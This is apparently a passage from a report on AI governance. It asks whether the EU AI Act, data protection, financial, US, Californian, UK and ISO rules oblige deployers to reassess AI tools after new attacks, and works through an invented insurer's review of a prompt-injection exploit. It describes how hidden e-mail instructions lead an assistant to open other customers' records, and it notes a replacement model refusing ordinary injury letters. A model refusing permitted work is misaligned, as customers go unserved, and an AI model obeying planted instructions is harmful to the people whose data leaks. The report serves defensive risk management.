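Of the three, the duty to suspend comes closest to covering outside threats, because it depends on what the deployer has reason to believe and can apply even if the system has not changed. The risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data. A working attack that exposes applicants' medical details, with no fix available, could therefore oblige the insurer to suspend its life insurance tool. Authorities have not yet tested this reading, since the article does not apply until December 2027.

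The duty has two weaknesses as a trigger for review. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, but not to follow news of attacks unless the instructions require it. An insurer that never reads researchers' reports may therefore never have a reason to suspend use. The article also requires suspension but does not mention partial measures, such as removing one data source, or set conditions for resuming use.

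Article 27 comes closer to requiring a reassessment. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI to price life or health insurance, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes the specific risks of harm to the people affected. Article 27(2) requires the deployer to update the assessment if it considers any part out of date. A new attack can make the description of risks out of date, but the deployer decides whether it has.

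Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months (Article 26(6)). That may be too short to investigate a newly disclosed flaw. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch about eight months after Varonis reported it, and by then a customer with only six months of logs could not have checked the first two months after the report.

### What providers must do

Providers of high-risk systems must collect data from deployers and other sources on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, and analyse it to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements (the European Commission's *Article 72*). Those requirements include cybersecurity, so a provider that learns of a new attack should consider whether its product still complies. The insurer benefits only if the provider tells it the result. The final Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidance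 with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start. The Commission had proposed dropping a standard format for these plans.

Article 73 deals with serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
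- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, it must report no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

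A researcher's demonstration on test accounts harms nobody, so it is not a serious incident. Even if the Copilot and Rovo products had been high-risk, the published flaws would not have required a report under Article 73 unless someone had found a victim. Confirmed theft of customers' data through one of the flaws might have required a report, as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

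Sources give different dates for when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply. The Future of Life Institute's page gives 2 August 2026 for Article 73. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The text gives some support for the earlier date, since the Omnibus set new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the general date of August 2026 still applies to provisions without a date of their own.

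The later dates are more plausible in practice. The rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so for now Articles 72 and 73 have no systems to apply to. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act except its bans. The Commission could settle the question in its guidance on incident reports, which it has published in draft (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

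### Substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new *conformity assessment*, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A new attack does not change the system or its purpose, so it is not a substantial modification, even if it makes the system much more dangerous.

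The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it makes such a change itself and the system remains high-risk. The deployer also takes on these duties if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, as in the recruitment example. The Omnibus strengthened the new provider's position by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation and known "limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this requirement by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

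It is less clear whether replacing the model behind a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification. The replacement might affect compliance, but the provider could also have planned for it in the original assessment. When Schnurr (2026) examined the issue in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* in June, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until it finishes them, the insurer could ask the provider of its life insurance tool which model changes the original assessment covers.

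### EU laws that already apply

Older EU laws address new threats more directly, and they apply whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess the effect on people before it processes personal data in a way likely to put them at high risk. Article 35(11) requires a review, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. The risk can change even if the system doesn't, so a working exploit against the e-mail assistant could be enough to require a review.

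The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to most insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 8(2) requires them to continuously assess cyber threats relevant to their systems and to review their risk scenarios at least once a year. An insurer covered by the act must therefore look for new attacks on its e-mail assistant, although the act doesn't mention generative AI.

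Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a financial institution meets the monitoring duty for high-risk systems by following its sector's rules on internal governance. The wording leaves some doubt about whether following those rules also meets the duty to suspend use of a system.

### US federal agencies and NIST

US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace M-24-10. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, described M-25-21 as current policy in July 2025. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies.

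Agencies must identify *high-impact* uses, which can affect, for example, people's privacy or access to benefits. Before deploying one, an agency must complete an impact assessment and put minimum safeguards in place. These safeguards include monitoring performance and harmful effects after deployment. The impact assessment must state when and how the agency will reassess the use. An agency could therefore make a newly published attack a reason to reassess, but the memorandum does not expressly require it.

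An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The officer must notify the budget office within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. A new attack could undermine the reasoning behind a waiver or an approval.

Agencies must also update their inventories of AI uses at least once a year, and the memorandum encourages them to keep their public inventories current between updates. According to GAO, generative AI uses across 11 agencies rose from 32 in the 2023 inventories to 282 in 2024. The 2023 inventories therefore included at most about 11% of the generative AI uses listed a year later.

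NIST's voluntary profile for generative AI (AI 600-1) suggests actions under numbered headings. These bear most directly on reassessment:

| Subject | Suggested action | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties | Continuously monitor third-party systems in use; plan for incidents and fallback arrangements | Govern 6.2 |
| Third parties | Reassess risks after adding retrieval or further training, or when using a third-party model in a way not covered by initial tests | Manage 3.1 |
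| Monitoring | Maintain a process for monitoring after deployment, particularly for false output and cyber risks | Manage 4.1 |
| Deactivation | Make sure that the system can be switched off when necessary | Govern 1.7 |
| Deactivation | Set criteria for switching it off, review them regularly, and escalate incidents that meet them | Manage 2.4 |

The action that mentions reassessment applies to changes in the system or its use. The monitoring and deactivation actions can cover outside threats only if the deployer writes criteria that include them. One such criterion would be "A working attack exists and no safeguard has stopped it in our tests."

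### California's risk assessment

California requires its state bodies to complete a risk assessment form, SIMM 5305-F, for every generative AI system they buy, renew or build. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (August 2025 edition) also covers free tools that staff enter state data into, and tools acquired before the form existed.

The form rates a system low, moderate or high in three categories, and the highest rating becomes the overall risk level:

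risk level = max(impact, data type, use case)

*Impact* is the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause, rated on the scale in the federal standard FIPS 199. The department's example rates low for impact, moderate for its role in the body's mission, and high for its data, which is confidential. Its overall level is high.

Taking the maximum prevents two lower ratings from offsetting a higher one, as they could in an average. But it also makes the level insensitive to new threats, and none of the three categories measures how likely an attack is. If a state body used the insurer's assistant, customers' personal information alone would put it at high on the day of approval. The published exploit and automatic sending could not raise the level further, whereas the insurer's AIVSS score rose from 5.8 to 7.2 after the same events.

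The form covers changes in features better. If a body later enables generative AI features that the form didn't describe, it must submit a new form for review. This rule appears to include features that a supplier switches on, so an approved e-mail product that gained a summary feature would need a new assessment. The body must also list on the form any features it will disable, including those that arrive with a renewal. The form records the model and version, but the rule doesn't clearly cover a new version with the same features. The rule sets no deadline for submitting the new form.

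Systems rated moderate or high must also meet minimum safeguards, including having a person verify the output. Sending output automatically would break that requirement. The body must also explain how it will verify that the risk level has not changed. The form lists changes to "use, data, privacy, cost" as examples, but not new attacks.

### Australia, the United Kingdom and ISO

Australian federal agencies must follow the government's policy for the responsible use of AI, which relies mainly on yearly reviews. If researchers publish an attack a month after a review, the next scheduled review isn't due for another 11 months. An agency can act sooner, and its security rules may require it to.

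The United Kingdom published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for a standard, EN 304 223. Both apply to developers and to *system operators*, a term that includes most deployers. Under Principle 3, these organisations analyse threats to their systems, review that analysis regularly, and repeat it when someone adds or changes a setting. Under Principle 12, they also keep logs and analyse them for unexpected behaviour.

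The code addresses the insurer's problem more directly than most of the binding rules do, because a regular review of threats has to consider new attacks even if the system hasn't changed. But the code doesn't set an interval for these reviews, so an organisation that reviews its threat analysis once a year could miss a new attack for months and still follow the code.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It is voluntary, but an organisation must meet its requirements to be certified, and a customer can demand certification in a contract. Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require new assessments of risk and impact at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. The organisation decides whether a newly published attack is a significant change. An insurer seeking certification could settle this in advance by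 listing "a working attack on a similar product" among its significant changes. Clause 9.3 also requires senior managers to consider relevant changes outside the organisation, but the organisation sets the intervals for this too.

### Does a new attack alone oblige a deployer to reassess?

The table applies this question to each instrument, assuming that the system and its use have not changed.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status | What prompts action | Is a new attack enough? |
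|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Reason to suspect a risk; a serious incident | Possibly, but the duty is to suspend use |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | From December 2027 | An assessment that is out of date | Yes, if the deployer considers it out of date |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Whoever changes a high-risk system | From December 2027 or August 2028 | A change to the system or its purpose | No |
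| EU data protection law, Article 35(11) | Organisations whose data use needed an impact assessment | In force | A change in risk | Yes, if it changes the risk |
| EU financial resilience law, Article 8(2) | Most financial companies | In force | Continuous assessment; yearly review | Yes, if the threat is relevant |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Issued April 2025 | The agency's own schedule and monitoring | Not expressly |
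| NIST AI 600-1 | Nobody | Voluntary | Changes in use; the deployer's own criteria | No |
| SIMM 5305-F | California state bodies | August 2025 edition | Purchases, renewals and new features | No |
| Australian policy | Federal agencies | In force | Twelve months since the last review | Not before the next review |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Voluntary | Regular threat reviews; changed settings | Yes, at the next threat review |
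| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification | Voluntary | Planned intervals; significant changes | Only if the organisation counts it as significant |

The laws and standards that impose duties in response to outside threats are mostly about data protection or security. Rules written for AI mostly impose duties based on what the deployer or supplier does, perhaps because an official can check whether someone enabled a feature or missed a yearly review. Showing that a deployer should have known about a particular research report is harder. Even where a new attack is enough to create a duty, that duty often depends on the deployer's own judgement that the risk has changed. A written trigger also gives the insurer evidence of how it made that judgement.

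CISA's June order avoids much of this uncertainty, because a new entry in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities can shorten an agency's deadline for fixing the flaw even if the agency's own systems have not changed. But the order does not require agencies to consider whether the use should continue. A new way of hiding instructions in an e-mail would also rarely qualify for the catalogue.

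## What happens in a review, and how can it end?

Few of these rules explain how to carry out a review, so the insurer had to plan its own. When the researcher published the exploit, the insurer held a short first review and let the use continue unchanged because staff still sent every reply. Months later, an administrator comparing the settings with the approval record found that the vendor had switched on automatic sending nine working days earlier.

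The second review had eight steps: contain the danger, confirm that the deployment is exposed, check the logs, retest, score the finding again, weigh the benefit against the remaining risk, decide, and update the approval record.

### Containing the danger

The head of customer service turned off automatic sending within the hour, before anyone knew whether the exploit worked on this assistant. She also paused the assistant's search of policy records, so staff looked up policies themselves during the review.

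Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends containing a problem before investigating it. Organisations should have at least one containment action they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the cause. The cause can be hard to isolate in an AI system because training data, retrieved documents and the user's request may all contribute.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, matches the action to the type of system. For an agent, staff disable tools and tighten permissions. For a system that retrieves documents, they isolate the suspect source. If the system has a memory, they copy it as evidence and then reset it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first.

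### Checking exposure and logs

The exploit works on the insurer's assistant only if a stranger's e-mail reaches the model, the model can search other customers' records, and the reply leaves the company without a check. The administrator tested each condition in the running system because a settings page can be wrong. All three had been true for nine working days. If any of them had been false, the insurer could have recorded the reason and kept the finding on file at a lower severity.

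The insurer then checked the logs for signs that anyone had exploited the weakness. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists what to look for: the sessions involved, the prompts and retrieved content, the records opened, the tools called, any data sent out and any changed settings. For each of the roughly 1,800 automatic replies the assistant had sent, the insurer checked whether the record it had opened belonged to the person who had written in. In 23 cases it belonged to someone else, and staff found an ordinary explanation for every one, such as a broker writing for a client.

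That comparison would miss an attacker who had forged a customer's address, so staff also searched the incoming e-mails for hidden text and the replies for outside links and images. They extended the search to the period before replies were sent automatically, when a tired employee could have approved a manipulated draft. They found nothing, but the vendor kept logs for only 90 days, so the insurer can't rule out an earlier theft and should note this in its approval record.

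Logs need to include the model's output. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a model generally won't produce the same output twice, so investigators can't recreate a lost reply by repeating the request. If the logs had shown a theft, the insurer would have had to preserve the evidence, work out whose data was stolen and check whether it had to notify customers and regulators.

### Retesting and scoring

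The insurer next tried the attack on a test copy of its assistant, using invented customers and 200 variations on the published exploit. In 9 of the 200 tests, the model requested another customer's record and the test copy let it open the record.

The vendor offered a setting, off by default, that limits the assistant to one customer's record. An employee confirms who is writing and selects that customer's record, and software outside the model refuses requests for any other. With the setting on, the model generated requests for another record in 11 of 200 tests, and the software refused all 11. The model was still as easy to manipulate, but the attacker no longer gained anything by manipulating it.

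A Microsoft security article notes that a change to a model's behaviour, unlike a conventional patch, may not be verifiable straight away. The company's readiness guidance therefore recommends a *watch period* after each stage of a repair, with written criteria for ending it. The insurer chose four weeks, and the period would end only if no request got past the barrier and nobody published a way around it.

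Turning off automatic sending lowered the score from 7.2 to 6.5, and partial credit for the barrier lowered it further, to 5.4. The insurer withheld full credit until the watch period ended.

### Weighing the benefit against the remaining risk

Suppose the insurer receives 600 e-mails a day, 200 of them routine. An employee needs seven minutes to answer one without the assistant and four minutes with a draft. Selecting the customer's record adds half a minute.

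| Option | Staff hours a day | Hours saved | What a stranger needs to get another customer's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sending, all records | 27 | 43 | One injected e-mail that works |
| Drafts only, all records | 40 | 30 | The same, plus an employee who misses it |
| Drafts only, one selected record | 45 | 25 | The same, plus a fault in the barrier |
| No assistant | 70 | 0 | A route that doesn't involve the assistant |

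Under the third option, an impostor could also persuade an employee to select the wrong record, but that was possible before the insurer had an assistant.

Nobody can give the insurer a reliable probability of attack, because nobody knows how often criminals try. The insurer can still compare the options. Moving from the first to the third adds 18 hours of work a day and puts two more obstacles in an attacker's way. Giving up the assistant would add another 25 hours and remove the remaining risk, which would already be much smaller.

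### Who takes part and who decides

The owner of the use case, here the head of customer service, knows what the assistant is worth and what staff would do without it. An assessor from the security team presents the exposure, logs and test results. The data protection officer considers the customers whose records are at risk. Whoever manages the vendor's contract explains what the insurer can demand. An employee who handles the drafts every day should attend too, since managers may not know how carefully staff check them.

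The owner should not decide alone, because her department gains from the assistant while customers would suffer most from a leak. Leaving the decision to the security team has the opposite problem, because that team would be blamed for a breach but wouldn't have to answer 600 e-mails by hand. The insurer gave the decision to its operations director, who is responsible for both the backlog and any leak.

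Microsoft's security controls for AI applications call for a security review and the business owner's sign-off before a model goes into service. They also separate the people who develop a model from those who review and deploy it. The Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline in an emergency, while engineers carry out the order and lawyers advise.

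Restricting a system should need fewer people than restoring it. At the insurer, the person on duty can turn off automatic sending without anyone else's approval, but turning it back on requires the director's approval and the assessor's written opinion. If the assessor objects and the director goes ahead, the record should include the objection.

### The possible outcomes

| Outcome | When it is suitable | What the decision should specify |
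|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | The attack can't reach the deployment, or a tested barrier stops it, and the recorded assumptions still hold | Why the finding doesn't matter here |
| Continue with restrictions | Less data, fewer tools or human approval blocks the harmful route, and the remaining use is worthwhile | Each restriction and how someone will check it |
| Move to another model or vendor | The problem lies with the present supplier, and a replacement has passed the same tests | A migration date and a fallback |
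| Suspend | The possible harm is serious, no tested restriction is available, and a solution is realistic | The evidence needed for return, an owner and a date to look again |
| Retire | No safe version is useful enough, or no solution is in sight | How to revoke access, recover data and keep the logs |

The insurer chose the first outcome too easily in its first review. The exploit was public, and only one employee's attention could stop a manipulated draft from being sent to a stranger. The vendor then removed that safeguard by changing one setting. Restricting the record search at the first review would have added the same half-minute per e-mail and made automatic sending much less dangerous.

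A suspension also needs an end date and a named owner. Without them, it can become a permanent ban that nobody decided on, or end when someone who needs the tool turns it back on.

### Restricting the system or waiting for a patch

A deployer can often restrict a system the same day but has to wait for the supplier to release a patch. The fix for CoSnitch took about eight months. A patch may also block only the route that researchers reported. Limiting which records the assistant can open still helps when someone finds a new wording for the attack or a new way to send data out.

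Microsoft's controls recommend listing the actions each agent function may take and prohibiting all others by default. Blocking known attack wording is weaker, and the company's readiness guidance treats it as a stopgap.

The controls suggest sending only low-confidence or high-impact outputs to a human reviewer, to prevent fatigue. That may work for honest mistakes, but an attacker can make a request for someone else's record look routine, so the insurer kept human approval for every reply. To check whether staff were reading the drafts, it occasionally inserted one containing an invented customer's details and counted how many employees caught it.

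For some flaws, no restriction helps. Ravia's team knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. A customer who had learned of such a flaw before the fix would have had to suspend the assistant or accept the risk. Even when a restriction is in place, the flaw still needs a patch, because the restriction is itself software that can fail.

### The US House of Representatives and Copilot

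Two legislatures have restricted generative AI tools over fears about where their data would go. In June 2023 the US House limited staff to the paid version of ChatGPT. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the House banned the commercial version of Microsoft Copilot on 29 March 2024. The House's Office of Cybersecurity had found a risk that Copilot would leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved, but it did not allege that a leak had occurred.

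The Chief Administrative Officer, Catherine Szpindor, cited that finding when she announced the ban in guidance to congressional offices. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) reported that the House would remove the product from all its Windows devices and block it that same day. Five days later, Szpindor told staff she planned to review a version designed for government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024).

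Copilot's return to the House took nearly 18 months. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported on 17 September 2025 that technical staff had been testing it since June and that a phased rollout would run through November. The House made up to 6,000 licences available for a year, with "heightened legal and data protections". FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) describes the deployment as a pilot. The pilot followed a process of more than two years that also covered ChatGPT, Gemini and other tools.

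The House accepted Copilot under different terms without concluding that the banned version had been safe, which is more like changing suppliers than lifting a suspension. The new terms may well address the 2024 finding. But EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all stole data through Microsoft 365 Copilot itself, and a customer that had approved Microsoft's cloud could still have been exposed. A review before a tool returns should therefore cover both the finding that caused the suspension and every relevant attack published during it.

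### The European Parliament's built-in AI features

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled writing assistants, text and web page summaries, and virtual assistants on the work devices of members and staff. Its IT department could not guarantee that the features were safe, because they sent data off the device for processing. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports that e-mail and calendars were unaffected.

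According to the internal e-mail quoted in Politico's report, reproduced in *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, technical staff were still assessing how much data went to service providers and considered it safer to keep the features off until this was "fully clarified". The OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) classes disabling the features as precautionary and says nobody had reported actual harm.

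"Fully clarified" is a reasonable aim but a poor condition for return, because people can disagree about whether it has been met. A more specific condition would list the features, the data each may send, the companies that may receive it, and who will verify this.

The restriction did not end the demand for AI. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that about 2,100 people, roughly 20% of staff, used AI every day, and that lawmakers kept using public chatbots to help write legislation. The Parliament was testing its own platform, which it might roll out from September. It was still building the platform in November, according to *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026). The platform runs on the Parliament's own systems and is meant for sensitive work, while commercial tools remain available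 for other tasks. Planned rules would forbid putting sensitive files into public tools.

These figures show that many people wanted chatbots while the approved tool for sensitive work was unfinished. There is no comparable count from before the February decision, so the figures don't show that the decision led anyone to use a chatbot.

When staff switch to an unapproved tool, their employer loses the contract terms, access limits and logs that came with the approved one. If the insurer suspended its assistant and staff pasted one letter in 20 into free chatbots, 300 customers' letters would go to companies with which it has no agreement in ten working days, even without an attacker. A suspension should come with something staff can use instead, such as standard reply templates or an approved assistant with no access to customer data. If the insurer can't offer an alternative, restricting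 the assistant may be safer than suspending it.

### How the insurer's review ended

On the tenth working day, the operations director decided that staff could use the assistant again, but only to draft replies. Staff would send every reply themselves, and the assistant could open only the record that an employee had selected.

During the review, the provider had given 60 days' notice that it would retire the pinned version. The insurer ran the old and replacement models side by side through the whole deployment. Given the same 200 planted e-mails, the replacement made 3 requests for another customer's record, compared with 11 for the old model, and the barrier blocked them all. But the replacement declined to answer 14 of 300 ordinary letters, compared with 2 for the old model. Most of those 14 were about injuries.

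The vendor revised the standing instructions, and refusals fell to 3. New instructions can also change how a model responds to an attack, so the insurer repeated the test with planted e-mails before moving one team to the new model. After two weeks without unusual complaints, it moved the other teams. If the replacement had failed, the insurer would have tested its reserve model from another provider.

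The updated approval record replaced three assumptions with five, each with a way to check it:

| Assumption | How the insurer checks it |
|---|---|
| Staff send every reply | Sends a test e-mail each week and after every vendor release |
| The assistant opens only the selected record | Runs the planted e-mails monthly and reads the log of refused requests |
| The provider does not train on the insurer's data | Reads the contract and any notice of changed terms |
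| The deployment calls the tested model version | Compares the version in the logs with the record and tracks its retirement date |
| A working exploit exists, but nobody has shown a way past the barrier | Follows researchers' reports on similar products |

The last assumption was missing from the original record. The new record also includes the score, the test results, the gap in the logs, the names of those who took part and the date of the next review.

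The director left automatic sending open as a possibility for routine enquiries and set out the evidence that would justify it:

- Customers sign in before asking a question, and software uses that identity to choose the record. No employee would be there to select it.
- Replies appear only in the signed-in customer's account and contain no outside images or links.
- The barrier has stopped the published attacks and new variations on them, in tests by someone outside customer service.
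- Staff have sent 3,000 routine drafts in a row without correcting a serious error, and have caught the flawed drafts planted among them.
- The vendor has agreed to give notice before it changes the sending or search settings.

At 200 routine e-mails a day, collecting 3,000 drafts takes 15 working days. If none contains a serious error, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, or roughly one bad reply a week. The planted drafts matter because an employee who approved everything unread would also make no corrections in 3,000 drafts.

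If the insurer meets all the conditions, it would start by using the system for a tenth of routine replies, and the person on duty would be able to turn it off.

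## How well does this monitoring work in practice?

The invented insurer took nine working days to notice that its vendor had switched on automatic sending, even though it had a good inventory and written triggers. Evidence about real organisations comes mostly from workshops and surveys. These show fairly well what people find difficult and what they claim to do, but they are poor evidence of whether monitoring prevents harm.

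### What practitioners find difficult

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, along with excerpts from 87 papers, all released by June 2025.

Participants wanted monitoring after deployment but had no agreed standards for it, and some were unsure what to measure. Two companies can therefore both claim to monitor an e-mail assistant even if one examines blocked tool requests every day and the other checks only that the service is running.

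Reporting routes were unclear too. One participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. If the insurer's assistant obeyed a planted instruction, the insurer could tell the vendor, the model provider or one of the public incident databases, which each have their own criteria. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents, so other deployers may never hear of them.

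Several complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. A vendor may have legal reasons to withhold its activity logs, because they can contain personal data and the vendor may have promised other customers confidentiality. It could likewise refuse the insurer's request to export logs.

Even when monitoring detects a problem, no one might act on it. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a discovery. How often to re-evaluate a system and what should trigger a re-evaluation remained open questions. Written triggers with named owners address a need that practitioners described, but that doesn't prove that the triggers work.

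All of this is opinion, mostly from people with a professional interest in the subject. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees were academic researchers and about 42 deployed or distributed AI systems, with some people counted in both groups. Nobody measured how common each problem was. The workshops also took place before researchers published most of the Copilot and Rovo flaws.

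### How many organisations assess their AI tools?

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". Of all respondents, 40% said their organisation reviewed tools periodically, 24% said it reviewed them once, 29% said it had no process and 7% didn't know.

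The question is about assessment before deployment, so "periodically" is hard to interpret. It could mean that an organisation reassesses each tool after approval, or that it checks new tools in batches. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence that organisations review uses again after approving them.

The Forum's survey had 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives (World Economic Forum). They were not a random sample, and people who answer a long security questionnaire probably work for organisations that take security seriously. The share with a process was 37% a year earlier, in a survey that had only 321 qualified respondents (World Economic Forum, *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 2025). The 27-point rise is too large to be chance, but part of it may reflect differences in who answered.

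A newer survey has a better sample and a less encouraging result. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers 2,112 businesses chosen at random. Of these, 21% had adopted some AI tools and another 10% were adopting or considering them. The survey then established whether this combined 31% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI:

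| Answer | Share of businesses using, adopting or considering AI |
|---|---|
| Practices or processes in place | 24% |
| Planned within 12 months | 38% |
| No plans | 31% |

The 24% figure understates how common these practices are among businesses already using AI, because it includes businesses that are only considering AI and have little to manage yet. But even if all the businesses with such practices were already using AI, they would make up only about 35% of users. Most UK businesses are very small, which explains much of the gap with the Forum's 64%. The questions also differ, and a company can have rules for using AI safely without assessing each tool.

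Neither survey shows how many organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems. The closest figures in DSIT's data are for lists of critical assets, which 29% of all businesses and 70% of large ones have. These lists may omit AI features inside other products, so the figures don't show how many organisations could match a finding to a deployment.

Other answers suggest that few businesses would hear of a finding. Only 11% had used or invested in threat intelligence in the previous year. Only 15% formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large businesses did.

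Knowing about a weakness doesn't always stop a business from adopting a product. An employee of a medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that its new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, which requires an extra proof of identity at login. The employee had raised the problem during implementation, but the business still adopted the database.

### More findings, and less time to handle them

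Organisations that do follow new flaws have more reports to read. On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on using AI to discover vulnerabilities. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said the number of reports they received had grown tenfold or more. The main bottleneck was *triage*, deciding which reports are genuine and which to handle first. Participants also described backlogs in publishing CVE records, missed repair deadlines and burnout.

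False reports have become harder to recognise. Participants noted that obviously poor AI-written reports were becoming rarer, while well-written reports of flaws that don't exist still took time to disprove. An assessor at the insurer should therefore look for evidence that somebody reproduced the attack, since detail and fluency are no longer signs of a good report.

If the number of findings tripled at the organisation with 40 use cases, and the same proportions matched and met a trigger, matching would take 50 hours a month instead of 17. There would be 15 reviews instead of five, and those reviews would take 180 hours.

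That calculation may be too pessimistic. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued at the forum that the CVE Program exists to name flaws, that the list is growing partly because more organisations report them, and that only a small share become urgent. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, supports his last point with a count of 146 newly disclosed high or critical flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, about 0.8% of those disclosed. At that rate, reopening a use case for every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would mean reacting to about 125 flaws for each one that attackers were known to use. But the number of exploited flaws had doubled from 71 in 2024, so the urgent work is growing too.

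The forum's evidence has limits. The organisers treated their polling as a trial. The largest group of participants worked on evaluating reports, assigning CVEs or coordinating disclosure, and only 17% mainly managed vulnerabilities inside an organisation. The discussion was about software in general, with little on generative AI deployments.

Attackers have also become faster. Google's threat researchers calculate that the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident response business Mandiant, estimates −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch was released.

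An average of −7 days does not mean that attackers exploit most flaws a week early. If they exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is

(9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7

The average also excludes the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. The 2025 figures may be out of date, because much had changed by the July forum. They are also a poor guide to prompt injection, because the published attacks on Copilot and Rovo have no known victims.

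If attackers exploited a flaw before the patch, an advisory comes too late to prevent the first thefts, but it still gives a deployer reason to search its logs. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond the common 90 days, because some intruders stay hidden for nearly 400 days. The insurer's vendor kept only 90 days of logs, too few to investigate an intrusion that long.

### Can a periodic committee keep up?

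Many organisations make decisions about AI in a committee that meets at fixed intervals. If findings arrive at random, the wait for the next meeting depends only on the interval:

| Committee meets | Average wait | Findings that reach a meeting within 3 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 43% | 100% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 10% | 47% |
| Quarterly | 46 days | 3% | 15% |
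| Yearly | 183 days | 1% | 4% |

The insurer allows 3 days to review a critical finding or confirmed attack and 14 days to review a high-severity finding. A committee that meets monthly would miss the 3-day limit nine times in ten, even if it decided every case at the first meeting. Yearly review seems to be common for security documents. DSIT found that 77% of UK businesses with cyber security policies had reviewed them within the past 12 months, but only 23% had done so within the past three months.

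A committee that meets periodically is therefore too slow to respond first. It can still approve the triggers, review what happened when they were met, and decide the future of a use case, as long as someone on duty can restrict the system without waiting for the committee.

The committee also needs to see fewer cases. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. AI now drafts many of the bank's fixes. People review every draft, and about 80% need no changes. A deployer that runs its own software can likewise patch ordinary flaws promptly and keep reviews for problems that no patch resolves. This approach doesn't help with a hosted assistant or with prompt injection.

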